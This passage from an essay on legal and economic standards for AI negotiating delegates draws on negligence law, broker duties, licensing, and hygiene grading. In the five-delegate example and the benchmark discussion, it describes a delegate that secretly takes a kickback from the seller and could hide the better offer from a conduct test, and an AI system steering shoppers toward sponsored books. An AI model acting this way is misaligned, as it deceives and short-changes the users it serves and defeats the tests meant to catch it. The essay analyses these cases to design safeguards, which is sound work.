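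Reported cases leave out many complaints, including those the parties settle quietly. An earlier study of complaints against Missouri lawyers, which Moffitt cites, found that just under 10% involved settlement or negotiation and that 22% of those succeeded. That study's category was much broader and could include a badly negotiated lease. Even so, a client who complains that her lawyer settled for too little is unlikely to succeed.

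Moffitt gives several reasons. Clients may not realise that a better deal was possible, or may blame the other side for being unreasonable. Courts also tend to treat negotiation as a matter of personal style that they shouldn't second-guess. And some clients lose for lack of one piece of evidence. In *Rogers v. Zanetti*, a Texas lawyer never told his client about an offer to settle for $450,000 and full control of a company. The client lost at trial and sued the lawyer. He lost again because he testified that he would have tried to settle, but not that he would have accepted that exact offer.

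Moffitt wants courts to examine settlement advice more critically. He compares negotiation to jazz, where there is no single right way to play but some notes are still wrong. He thinks clients can hardly ever enforce the competence standard that now applies to lawyers' negotiation.

### When the outcome would have been the same

The law on criminal defence lawyers shows how a competence standard can tolerate poor work. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of David Washington, who had pleaded guilty to three murders and been sentenced to death. He argued that his lawyer had done too little to find evidence, such as character witnesses and a psychiatric report, that might have persuaded the judge to spare him.

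The Court set a two-part test. First, the defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, judged by the profession's normal practice. Second, he must show a reasonable probability that the outcome would have been different without the lawyer's mistakes. A probability is "reasonable" if it is high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome, so it can be less than 50%. The Court found that Washington had shown neither.

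A conviction can stand despite deplorable work by the defense lawyer if the evidence against the client was overwhelming. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this because it reasoned that the constitutional right to a lawyer exists to make trials fair. It said that improving the quality of lawyering is an important aim, but not the purpose of that right. It also declined to write a detailed list of duties because it thought such a list would restrict lawyers' tactical choices and distract them from fighting for their clients.

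The Court also worried about hindsight, since almost any decision can look foolish after a defeat. It expected close scrutiny to bring a great many challenges and make lawyers less willing to take on poor defendants. It required proof of an effect on the outcome partly because lawyers' mistakes are often harmless, and because the state, which would have to hold the new trial, can't prevent them.

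Justice Thurgood Marshall, in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, replied that "reasonable" was too vague to guide lawyers or judges. He also thought it unfair to make defendants prove that a better lawyer would have changed the outcome, because the evidence they need may be missing from the record if their lawyer never looked for it. He thought even an obviously guilty defendant is entitled to a competent defense at trial.

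His point about missing evidence also applies to bargaining. If a broker never asks for a lower price, the record doesn't show whether the seller would have accepted one, so the worst negotiators leave the least evidence of what they could have got.

But courts use *Strickland* to decide whether a conviction should stand, which is a different question from whether the lawyer served the client well. Overturning a conviction means a new trial years later, with witnesses who may have died or forgotten what they saw, so courts have good reason to demand proof that the lawyer's mistake affected the outcome. There is less reason to demand that proof before a company has to fix a fault in its service, because the fix is usually much less drastic. In a price negotiation, a mistake that raises the price by $300 has changed the outcome by definition, so the second part of the test would excuse only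 mistakes that had no effect on the deal.

### Brokers and the best available price

Some professionals have to aim higher than adequate service. American stockbrokers, for example, owe their customers *best execution*. Rule 5310 of FINRA, the body that supervises American brokerage firms, requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security, so that the price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". The factors in judging this diligence include the size of the trade, how much prices are moving and how many markets the broker checked.

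Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. One market offers them at $50.02 each and another at $50.00. A broker who uses the first without checking the second costs her $20. It makes no difference whether she would have paid $50.05 on her own or $50.02 was a normal price that morning.

The best execution rule requires a broker to make a careful effort to get the best price, but a broker who does so and still misses a better offer has complied. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15*, from July 2026, connects this to an agent's general duty to act in the principal's best interest. It adds that best execution also applies when a firm trades with the customer on its own account, so a firm can't escape the duty by becoming the counterparty.

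Brokerage firms that don't review every order must regularly compare the prices they obtain with those other markets would have given them. They can because stock markets record prices to the fraction of a second. Ms Ziegelheim had no such record of what her husband would have conceded.

American rules on investment advice have moved in the same direction. For decades, a broker's recommendation only had to be *suitable*, which meant the broker needed reasonable grounds to think it fitted the customer's circumstances. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when making recommendations, and not to put their own interests first. They must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives.

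Two funds might track the same share index, one charging 0.1% a year and the other 1%, which is $10 and $100 a year on a $10,000 investment. If an index fund suits the customer, both funds are suitable, and a broker who earned more from the expensive one could once have recommended it fairly safely. Now the broker would need a good reason related to the customer.

In Regulation Best Interest, the Securities and Exchange Commission did not require brokers to find the single best investment, which would have been close to impossible with thousands of funds to choose from. It also declined to put brokers under exactly the same fiduciary duty as investment advisers, and critics complained that it never precisely defined "best interest". Still, a recommendation can clearly break the rule even if it leaves the customer better off than not investing.

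### A profit that belonged to someone else

*Loyalty*, which means acting for the principal's interests rather than one's own or a third party's, can be stricter still. The standard English example is *Boardman v Phipps*, which the House of Lords decided in 1966. Tom Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a textile company. He and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, thought the company was badly run. Using information they had obtained while acting for the trust, they bought most of the remaining shares with their own money and reorganised the business.

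The plan made the trust about £47,000 on its shares and the two men about £75,000 on theirs. The trust could not buy the extra shares without a court's permission, and its managing trustee did not want to. Another beneficiary, John Phipps, sued anyway. The Lords held by three votes to two that Boardman and Tom Phipps had to account for their profit, because they had made it through their position and without the fully informed consent they needed. The courts accepted that the two men had acted honestly and allowed them generous payment for their work.

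The family would have had no case in negligence, because Boardman's work was excellent and the trust lost nothing. But the principal's gain, which is all that a better-than-unaided-human standard measures, was no defence to a claim about loyalty.

The decision looks harsh, and the two dissenting judges saw no real conflict between the men's interests and the trust's. The best argument for it is that an adviser who hopes to buy the shares himself has a reason not to suggest that his client buy them, and a court can't easily tell afterwards what he would have advised otherwise. Taking away the profit removes that reason. An adviser who wants to keep the profit can tell the client everything first and ask for permission.

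### The estate agent's own house

An agent can follow all of these rules and still work less hard for clients than for himself. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes near Chicago that estate agents sold for clients with homes that agents sold for themselves. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for differences such as size and location.

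Commissions are an obvious explanation. Sellers in such studies typically pay a commission of about 6% of the price, but several people share it, and the seller's agent may keep about 1.5% of the price. If another two weeks of viewings would raise the price by $10,000, the seller would gain $9,400 and the agent $150, so the agent may well prefer to recommend today's offer and move on to the next house. An agent selling their own house would keep nearly all of the $10,000.

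On a $300,000 home, 3.7% is $11,100. The extra wait can't account for much of that, because even at 8% annual interest, 9.5 days on $300,000 would cost only about $625. Consistent with their explanation, Levitt and Syverson also found a bigger gap where agents had a greater information advantage.

Another possibility is that agents own better houses. They may buy more shrewdly or renovate the kitchen before selling, and a count of bedrooms and bathrooms wouldn't show the difference. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, tested this with sales in Phoenix and Atlanta. They first found a similar premium of 3% to 4%, but it disappeared when they included information from the listings' written descriptions. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), concludes that earlier studies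 had wrongly attributed the premium to agents' superior information when it came from differences in the houses.

This is a serious challenge to the 3.7% figure, but it may not be decisive. If agents describe their own homes better, or tidy them more carefully before writing the description, then adjusting for the description also removes some of the extra effort the study is meant to measure. A paper presented at a 2019 American Economic Association conference still found that agents sold their own homes at a premium, and at a larger one where agents colluded. The safest reading is that the commission gives agents a reason to settle early, but nobody knows how much this costs their clients.

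A lawsuit would do little about this even if Levitt and Syverson are right. An agent who recommends a decent offer after three weeks has done what competent agents do. A client would struggle to prove that a better buyer was about to appear. A 3.7% shortfall on one house could easily be bad luck, so the pattern is visible only across thousands of sales.

### Applying these duties to a cheap delegate

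An AI delegate doesn't owe any of these duties. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. If anyone owes the buyer care and loyalty, it is the provider. But an agent must consent to act for the principal, and a provider could argue that it only supplies a tool, like a company that sells calculators. That argument is weaker when the provider runs the product on its own computers and advertises it as negotiating for the buyer.

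Even if the provider is an agent, the duty of care in section 8.08 is subject to any agreement between the two sides. A professional's client may discuss such terms with him, but the user of a cheap app will probably tap "accept" without reading them, and could waive the duty without knowing that it was owed to her.

The standard also depends on what counts as "similar circumstances", which could be those of a human car broker or of other cheap delegates. Comparing the app with a human broker seems too demanding if it charges 50 cents and doesn't claim professional skill, but comparing it with other apps seems too lenient if they are all careless. *Bolitho* addresses this problem for doctors by letting a court reject a common practice that has no logical basis. A court could likewise accept that a 50-cent delegate uses a small model and still find no logical basis for instructing it to stop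 after one counteroffer.

A low price is also a weaker excuse for mediocre work from software than from a person. A human broker who haggles for another hour gives up money he could have earned elsewhere, while another round of haggling may cost an AI delegate's provider only a few cents of computing.

A licensing examination would be easy to run. Experts could estimate how a minimally competent human negotiator would do in each of a hundred test negotiations, and the delegate would have to match the average of those estimates. One examination would cover every copy, though the delegate would need to retake it after each update. But the result might not predict how the delegate would perform in real work. GPT-4.1's scores differed so much between the two marketplace tests that a similar gap between a candidate's two papers on the same subject would alarm a bar examiner.

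Lawsuits are poorly suited to this, because hardly anyone would sue over $300. But the proof that clients like the ones in California can't supply may be easier to get for software. A lawyer can't renegotiate the same settlement a thousand times, but a provider can run delegate A against thousands of similar sellers, with and without one more round of haggling, and compare the average prices. The comparison would show what the instruction costs buyers as a group, though not what a particular seller would have accepted. Levitt and Syverson also looked for the estate agents' shortfall at the group level.

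This makes regular reviews, like those brokers carry out, a better fit than individual negligence claims. A provider could be required to check its delegate's prices every few months against those that other methods obtain, and to correct any avoidable shortfall. The check would be fairly simple for a new phone or a standard hotel room, which have plenty of comparable prices. For a used car, the reviewer would have to work from recent sales of roughly similar cars, and would face the same problem as the studies of estate agents' houses, since a car that cost $300 more may simply have been better.

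## The case for requiring no more than the floor

A stricter standard protects buyers only if someone sells a delegate that meets it at a price they can afford. Most people who buy a used car or dispute a phone bill have nobody to bargain for them, and a human professional would often charge more than he could save them. A mediocre delegate may be the only help they can get. This is the main argument for making the floor the only legal condition for selling a delegate.

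### A $5 delegate and a $150 delegate

Suppose the car buyer, who would pay $9,700 on her own, can choose between two delegates. One charges $5 and gets the car for $100 less. The other runs on a stronger model, charges $150 and gets the car for $200 less.

| | Price of car | Fee | Total | Better off than alone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | $9,700 | none | $9,700 | |
| $5 delegate | $9,600 | $5 | $9,605 | $95 |
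| $150 delegate | $9,500 | $150 | $9,650 | $50 |

The expensive delegate is the better negotiator, but the cheap one leaves the buyer with more money. Suppose a regulator requires delegates to save at least $200 on a purchase like this, so the cheap one can no longer be sold. The expensive one would still leave her $50 better off than haggling alone, but its provider wants the $150 fee in advance, and she has committed her savings to the car. She therefore haggles alone and ends up $95 worse off than before the rule. Even if she could find the $150, the rule would cost her $45.

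Larger purchases can reverse the result. If both delegates saved ten times as much for the same fees, the cheap one would leave her $995 better off and the expensive one $1,850.

The example also assumes that better bargaining is expensive. Delegate A, by contrast, skipped a round of haggling that would have cost its provider almost nothing and brought the price down to $9,300. Suppose that A charges $5 too, and that a rule requires the extra round. If the provider complies, the buyer gains $395 instead of $95. If the provider leaves the market and she has no other delegate, she gains nothing. On these figures, the rule helps buyers on average if at least about a quarter of them have a provider that complies. A provider that only has to change a line of instructions has little reason to leave. With the $150 delegate, buyers lose $45 even if every provider upgrades.

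The access argument, like RAND's case for releasing self-driving cars early, depends on the assumption that a stricter rule removes or delays the product instead of improving it. That assumption is plausible when the rule requires a much better model, but not when it requires ordinary care with the model the provider already has.

### The record of occupational licensing

A licence is a legal minimum for selling a service, so its effects give some idea of what a higher bar for delegates might do. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019) reports that American states together licensed 73 occupations in 1950 and more than 500 by the late 1960s. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets argued in 1945 that licensing could raise prices, reduce the number of practitioners and worsen service. Berk and van Binsbergen cite later studies of accountants, dentists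 and optometrists that support this view.

The effect on quality is less clear. The encyclopedia article *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* calls it ambiguous. One reason is that a licence can improve its holders' work while higher prices push some customers to do the job themselves or go without.

In 2023 the economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared American states that license an occupation with states that don't. They found that licensing raised wages and reduced employment, and they estimated that it destroyed about 12% of the total value that workers and customers got from an occupation. Customers paid more but also valued the service more, which made up for about 80% of the price increase. Workers bore most of the loss, partly because they had to pay for the required training. On this evidence customers as a group lose a little from licensing, though those who wanted a cheaper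 service may lose more.

Licences also do little about practitioners who perform badly after they qualify. About 6% of American doctors have a malpractice settlement or conviction on their record, but Berk and van Binsbergen report that only 290 of 931,921 lost their licences in 2015. They suspect that many malpractice cases reflect difficult operations more than bad doctors. Seven percent of financial advisers have a record of misconduct. Employers fire about half of them, and about half of those fired find another job in the industry.

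### What an informed buyer would know

Even if a better delegate is available, an adult who understands what she is getting may prefer a modest one. When buying a car, for example, she might want it today, or dislike having software push the seller to his lowest price. People make similar choices when they buy cheap haircuts and basic insurance, and a regulator who forbids the choice replaces her priorities with his own.

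Taken by itself, this argument also counts against the floor. A busy buyer might knowingly let a delegate pay $9,800, $100 more than she would pay alone, to save an afternoon at the dealer's. A defender of the floor can answer that the unaided result includes her time, so paying $9,700 and losing an afternoon is worse for her than paying $9,800. That seems right, but then a test based only on prices would fail some delegates that their principals have good reason to use.

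Consent also requires more information than the slogan "a third better than you would do alone" provides. A more useful notice would look like this:

| In tests with similar sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| People bargaining alone | $9,700 |
| This delegate | $9,600 |
| This delegate with one more round of haggling | $9,300 |
| The best delegate tested | $9,000 |

She would also need to know the fees, how often the delegate does worse than people bargaining alone, and whether sellers pay the provider. If she is an unusually good haggler, she would need to know that the first row doesn't apply to her.

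Hardly anyone who saw the third row would choose A as it stands, because they would give up $300 for nothing. If the extra round took two days, some buyers would sensibly decline it. So consent can justify a shortfall when the principal gets something else she wants in return, such as speed or a lower fee, but it is hard to imagine her giving informed consent when she gets nothing.

The provider also can't fill in the third row of the notice unless it has tested the extra round. A careless provider could truthfully say that it doesn't know what A leaves behind, but if that answer were acceptable, the least careful companies would have the least to disclose. Anyone who relies on informed consent therefore has to require some testing of obvious improvements, which the floor alone doesn't require.

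### A shortfall that customers can't see

Defenders of the floor can rely on competition to solve the remaining problem. The law removes delegates that leave people worse off, and competition among the rest rewards those that get the best deals. This works well for goods whose quality buyers can judge. Car buyers, for example, can see a car's colour before they buy it and learn how reliable it is by driving it.

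With other goods, buyers can't judge the quality even afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these *credence goods* in 1973. After a typical car repair, for example, the customer can tell that the engine runs, but not whether it needed the new part she paid for. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, who reviewed the theory in 2006, distinguish several ways a seller can exploit this, including doing too little work, doing too much, and charging for work he never did.

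Unclaimed value fits the description, and A's fault is providing too little service. The buyer sees the price she paid, but not the lowest price the seller would have accepted or how much another round of negotiation would have saved her. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger model did.

Suppose a rival offers the extra round and charges $6 instead of $5. Buyers who can compare only the fees will choose A and give up $300 to save $1. Competition could even make delegates haggle less. Extra rounds take time and occasionally lose the buyer a car. Customers notice both but don't see the money saved, so providers competing for satisfied customers have a reason to settle quickly.

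Reputation usually limits such problems, but it relies on customers finding out what they got. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) concluded that when buyers can't observe quality before they buy, reputation can do a lot to stop it from deteriorating but can't work perfectly. Reputation should do even less when buyers don't learn the quality after the purchase either. Restaurant kitchens are a partial example, since a diner who falls ill may not know which meal was responsible. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's good name.

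The problem is smaller where prices are easy to compare. A buyer whose delegate pays $900 for a new phone can look up what other shops charge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that markets for credence goods can work well if, among other conditions, customers can verify what service they received or sellers are liable for inadequate service. A delegate could make its service verifiable by giving its principal a full record of the negotiation. She could then see that it made one counteroffer and stopped, though she might not know that this was a mistake.

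Repeated tests of a delegate can reveal a shortfall that no single buyer could detect. Competition may therefore work once someone publishes the results. This is a reason to require published test results even if the floor remains the only condition for sale.

### When a higher minimum helps buyers

Economists have modelled minimum quality standards since the 1970s and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what buyers know and how easily good suppliers can expand.

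In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that quality generally deteriorates in markets where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't, and that a minimum standard improves welfare in some of these markets. To see why it doesn't in all of them, suppose half of all delegates are worth $300 to a buyer and the other half $100, before fees. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average, $200. If a good delegate costs its provider $220 per negotiation, the good providers leave. Only the weak delegates remain, and if each costs $60 to provide, each sale creates $40 of value. A standard that excludes the weak delegates brings back the good ones, which create $80 per sale. But if a weak delegate costs only $5 to provide, each sale already creates $95, and the same standard reduces the value created.

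Leland's standard is more likely to help where quality costs little to provide, according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist. A's missing round is a good example. Leland also warned that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. The companies with the strongest models would gain from a standard that only their delegates could meet.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed with Leland that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but found that several of his other conclusions do not hold under different assumptions about suppliers' costs.

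In another model, a standard helps buyers by making sellers compete harder. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, starts with sellers that choose different qualities partly to avoid competing on price. A standard forces the low-quality seller to improve its product, which makes it a closer substitute for the high-quality one and intensifies price competition. The high-quality seller then improves its own product to set it apart again, but the standard limits how far apart the two can be in quality. Buyers choose higher qualities than before, and a well-chosen standard improves welfare overall.

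This happens because quality in Ronnen's model raises fixed costs, which don't grow with the number of customers. Training a better model is a fixed cost, but running a bigger one for every negotiation is not. The result also depends on how companies compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) kept the fixed costs but had companies compete by choosing how much to produce, with prices adjusting afterwards. A mild standard then always reduced total welfare. Software companies can usually serve another customer at short notice, so Ronnen's version seems closer to the market for delegates, except when computing capacity is scarce. In Ronnen's model, though, buyers can recognise quality, which buyers of delegates mostly can't do.

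Berk and van Binsbergen offer the strongest theoretical support for a low bar. They model a profession in which skill is scarce and some practitioners are charlatans who know they can't do the job. Customers realise this and pay less. Say 60 experts and 40 charlatans can each serve one customer. The keenest customer would pay $200 for an expert's help, the next $199, and so on. With a 60% chance of getting an expert, the hundredth customer will pay about $60, and that becomes the price for everyone. If a regulator removes all the charlatans, only 60 customers can get help and the price rises to about $140.

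| | With charlatans | Without charlatans |
|---|---|---|
| Customers served | 100 | 60 |
| Chance of genuine help | 60% | 100% |
| Price | about $60 | about $140 |
| Total gain to customers | about $3,000 | about $1,800 |

Customers as a group lose even though nobody cheats them any more, because the experts face less competition and charge more. For the same reason, customers in this model also lose if the government only publishes the charlatans' names. Berk and van Binsbergen want anyone who proposes such a rule to show which of the model's assumptions fails, but they don't conclude that all such rules should be abolished.

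At least two of them look doubtful for AI delegates. A provider can run one good delegate for 100 customers as easily as for 60, so the supply of skill isn't fixed and removing the weak delegates needn't create a shortage. And customers in the model know the odds and pay accordingly, while the car buyer who reads "a third better" doesn't know that A skips a round. Their warning about competition could still come true if only two or three companies had models good enough to pass a strict standard.

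Even a standard that raises total welfare can hurt some buyers. Berk and van Binsbergen describe a 1986 model by Shapiro in which licensing forces practitioners to train more, which tends to benefit customers who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who don't, such as the buyer who was happy with the $5 delegate.

### Grades in restaurant windows

A regulator who doesn't want to take the cheap delegate off the market could grade it instead. The standard example is Los Angeles County, where inspectors had long scored restaurants for hygiene out of 100. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998 each inspected restaurant received a card showing an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was lower. Cities within the county could require restaurants to display the card, and most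 did within a year. The county still had a legal minimum, and closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared the periods before and after the change. Where display was compulsory, inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A raised revenue by 5.7% and a B raised it by less than 1%, while a C lowered it by about 1%. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Officials and commentators cited this estimate in many of the debates that led nearly 30 places around the world to adopt similar grades.

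The hospital result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the data back to 1983 and found that Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak, linked to contaminated eggs, just before the cards arrived. Illness was already falling across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by about 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, and found the same "effect". It disappeared when they used a corrected method to compare Los Angeles with those counties.

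In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but conceded that the difference was insignificant against the rest of Southern California. They suggested the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found that implausible. The drop appeared at once across a region of more than 55,000 square miles, while inspectors needed months to reach the 20,000 or so restaurants in Los Angeles, so the outbreak is a much better explanation.

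Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings about scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to show that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors hadn't simply become more lenient. Without that evidence, the rise in scores could be partly due to leniency. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, which either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors could explain. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of over 700,000 inspections in ten places, found flaws in how officials design and run such systems, and in New York the scores depended heavily on which inspector came. The evidence that customers respond to a simple grade holds up best.

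A tester could grade delegates more consistently than inspectors grade kitchens by giving every delegate the same negotiations. But providers could train their delegates for the test. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that Leslie raised a similar concern about grading health insurers. He thought insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor, and that one grade wouldn't suit both customers who want low costs and customers who want the best care. Likewise, a buyer in a hurry and a buyer who wants the lowest possible price would need different grades for the same delegate.

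Leaving disclosure to providers would probably produce large gaps. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, led to a grade online after the county introduced voluntary grades in 2011. Presentation also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the review site Yelp to display hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants. The scores reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, according to an earlier summary of the study, and a prominent alert reduced it by a further 9%. A delegate's grade should therefore appear where people choose a delegate, not in the terms of service.

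### The floor as a condition for sale

The floor is a reasonable legal minimum for cheap delegates that handle small purchases, as long as buyers can see independent test results and easily switch. Better bargaining on such purchases may cost more than it saves, and banning delegates that only meet the floor would mostly hurt people who can't afford anything else. The case weakens as the stakes rise. Someone who uses a delegate to buy a house has few chances to learn from a bad result, and a shortfall of a few percent could cost her more than any likely fee for a better delegate.

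If an improvement costs almost nothing and customers can't tell when it is missing, a regulator should be able to require it. Such a rule keeps the $5 delegate on sale and makes it better. The defender's arguments give little reason to oppose the rule, because hardly any provider would leave the market over it, no informed buyer would turn down the improvement, and competition is unlikely to supply it.

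Of the three things distinguished earlier (permission, a certificate of good service and a release from blame), these arguments support only permission. The $5 delegate deserves its place on the market because it is cheap and some buyers have no alternative, but neither fact shows that it bargains well. Los Angeles County likewise let a restaurant with a score of 72 stay open but gave it a C.

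## The floor as one test among several

Anyone who grades delegates the way Los Angeles grades restaurants has to decide what goes into the grade. The comparisons with drivers, lawyers and brokers suggest four tests, each of which detects a different failure:

| Test | What the tester compares | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The delegate's result and the unaided result | Delegating left the principal worse off |
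| Captured share | The delegate's share of the bargaining range and a stated comparator's | Weak bargaining |
| Conduct | The delegate's steps and a competent negotiator's | Carelessness, whatever the price |
| Loyalty | The principal's interests and the interests the delegate served | Working for the provider, the seller or someone else |

The comparator for captured share below is the competent broker who would pay $9,300 for the car, which works out at 35%.

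### Five delegates and one car

The buyer would pay $9,700 alone. Delegate A pays $9,600 because it skips a free round of haggling, and B bargains its way down to $9,000. Now add three more:

- C gets the seller down to $9,000 and then turns the offer down. It pays $9,200 instead, and the seller passes $200 of that to C's provider.
- D accepts the seller's opening offer without checking anything, and the offer happens to be $9,000.
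- E prepares well and haggles sensibly, but another buyer turns up while it is holding out for a better price, and it ends up paying $9,750.

| Delegate | Price | Captured share | Floor | Share of at least 35% | Conduct | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,600 | 20% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| B | $9,000 | 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | $9,200 | 40% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
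| D | $9,000 | 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| E | $9,750 | 12.5% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

If the floor were the only test, A, B, C and D would pass and only E would fail, which bargained more competently than A or D. D would look as good as B without the conduct test, and C would look better than A without the loyalty test.

C passes on conduct despite its corrupt decision because the seven sound decisions before it would earn C 0.875 on Microsoft's process score. A stricter test that failed any delegate for refusing a better offer would catch C this time. But the provider could get around that test by having C stop haggling at $9,200, so there would be no record of a $9,000 offer.

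### What the kickback costs the buyer

The seller keeps $9,000 whether or not he pays the kickback, so the whole $200 comes from the buyer. She is still $500 better off than she would have been alone. If the floor were the only rule, C's provider could have taken up to $700 and still met it. A disloyal provider could keep more when the buyer is worse at haggling.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. Under agency law, a human agent owes the principal all the benefits of his work, so the user has lost whatever part she didn't receive. By that measure C's buyer is $200 short, even though she came out ahead. Her gain doesn't excuse the provider, just as the beneficiaries' gain didn't excuse the solicitor in *Boardman v Phipps*. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which is mainly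 about developers who profit from keeping users engaged, treats a conflict of interest as a breach of loyalty even if it does no harm.

Tests of results can miss this kind of influence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which an AI system tried to persuade shoppers to choose e-books that the researchers had randomly labelled as sponsored. People chose the sponsored books much more often than when a search page displayed them prominently. The researchers also measured whether people preferred keeping their book to receiving a dollar, and found no significant drop. The books may have been just as good, or the measure may have been too crude to detect a loss. Either way, a test based on that measure would not have detected that the system was steering people towards whichever books were sponsored.

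A benchmark described as testing "loyalty" may not catch C either. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests delegates in 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits, and counts a breach of loyalty when a delegate agrees to terms beyond its principal's limit. C paid $800 less than the buyer's limit, so its purchase would not count as a breach. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty as keeping the principal's secrets from the other side and not falling for manipulative claims, and C could do both perfectly. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) does check whether payments from vendors influence a delegate, but in only three of its 47 scenarios. The one model tested, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions spelling out its duties and passed all three, which is too few to show much.

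These benchmarks do find other serious failures. In Liu's tests of 17 open models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty, such as keeping the principal's limit secret or asking before exceeding the delegate's authority. A simple rule-based negotiator captured 70% of the value available to it, and nothing at all once Liu added a sentence revealing its limit. (Liu programmed the counterparty to exploit any such slip fully, which real ones often fail to do.)

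### Who has to disclose a kickback

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an August brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, reports that no rule or standard procedure makes companies disclose conflicts of interest in their AI agents. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility. In theory they should cover agents, but nobody knows yet whether or how regulators will apply them. The commission's past cases against AI companies have been about exaggerated advertising.

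The most direct proposal in Congress is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner put forward in June 2026 and which was still a discussion draft when the brief came out. It would require providers to register with the commission and bar their agents from benefiting the provider "to the detriment of the user". The effect of that bar would depend on what counts as a detriment. C's provider could say there was none, because the buyer paid $500 less than she would have alone. She could reply that she paid $200 more than the seller was asking. Unless the law specifies which comparison to use, a rule meant to secure loyalty could end up requiring only that agents meet the floor.

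Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. They doubt that courts would find the duty in existing agency law, because users don't control an agent's actions directly enough. Under their proposal, companies would:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions
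- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- use the data they collect only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to more
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

They don't think disclosure is enough by itself, since users may lack the time or skill to evaluate it and can't see the options the agent passed over. They also expect lawsuits to achieve little, because steering is invisible and each user loses only a small amount.

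A provider could accept such duties by contract without waiting for Congress. In April 2026, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted them. Companies that sell software to law firms often do accept limited duties as the firm's agent, because lawyers need those duties in place to keep client communications privileged. That suggests the consumer terms reflect a commercial choice more than a technical obstacle.

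### What beating a human shows

Applying the floor requires knowing the price the buyer would get unaided, and the captured-share test may require knowing the price a competent human would get. Researchers who compare AI systems with people have recently given more thought to what such comparisons prove.

The standard depends a lot on which people researchers recruit for the comparison. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, so a claim of "human-level" performance holds only for that sample and that benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. That would support a general claim about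 a delegate, though a particular buyer may haggle much better or worse than the average adult.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task. The AI did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, and on three it did no better than either person. On the others, whether the AI counts as better than an unaided human could depend on which person it is compared with. The benchmark's developers treat each human attempt as a point of comparison, not an ideal solution.

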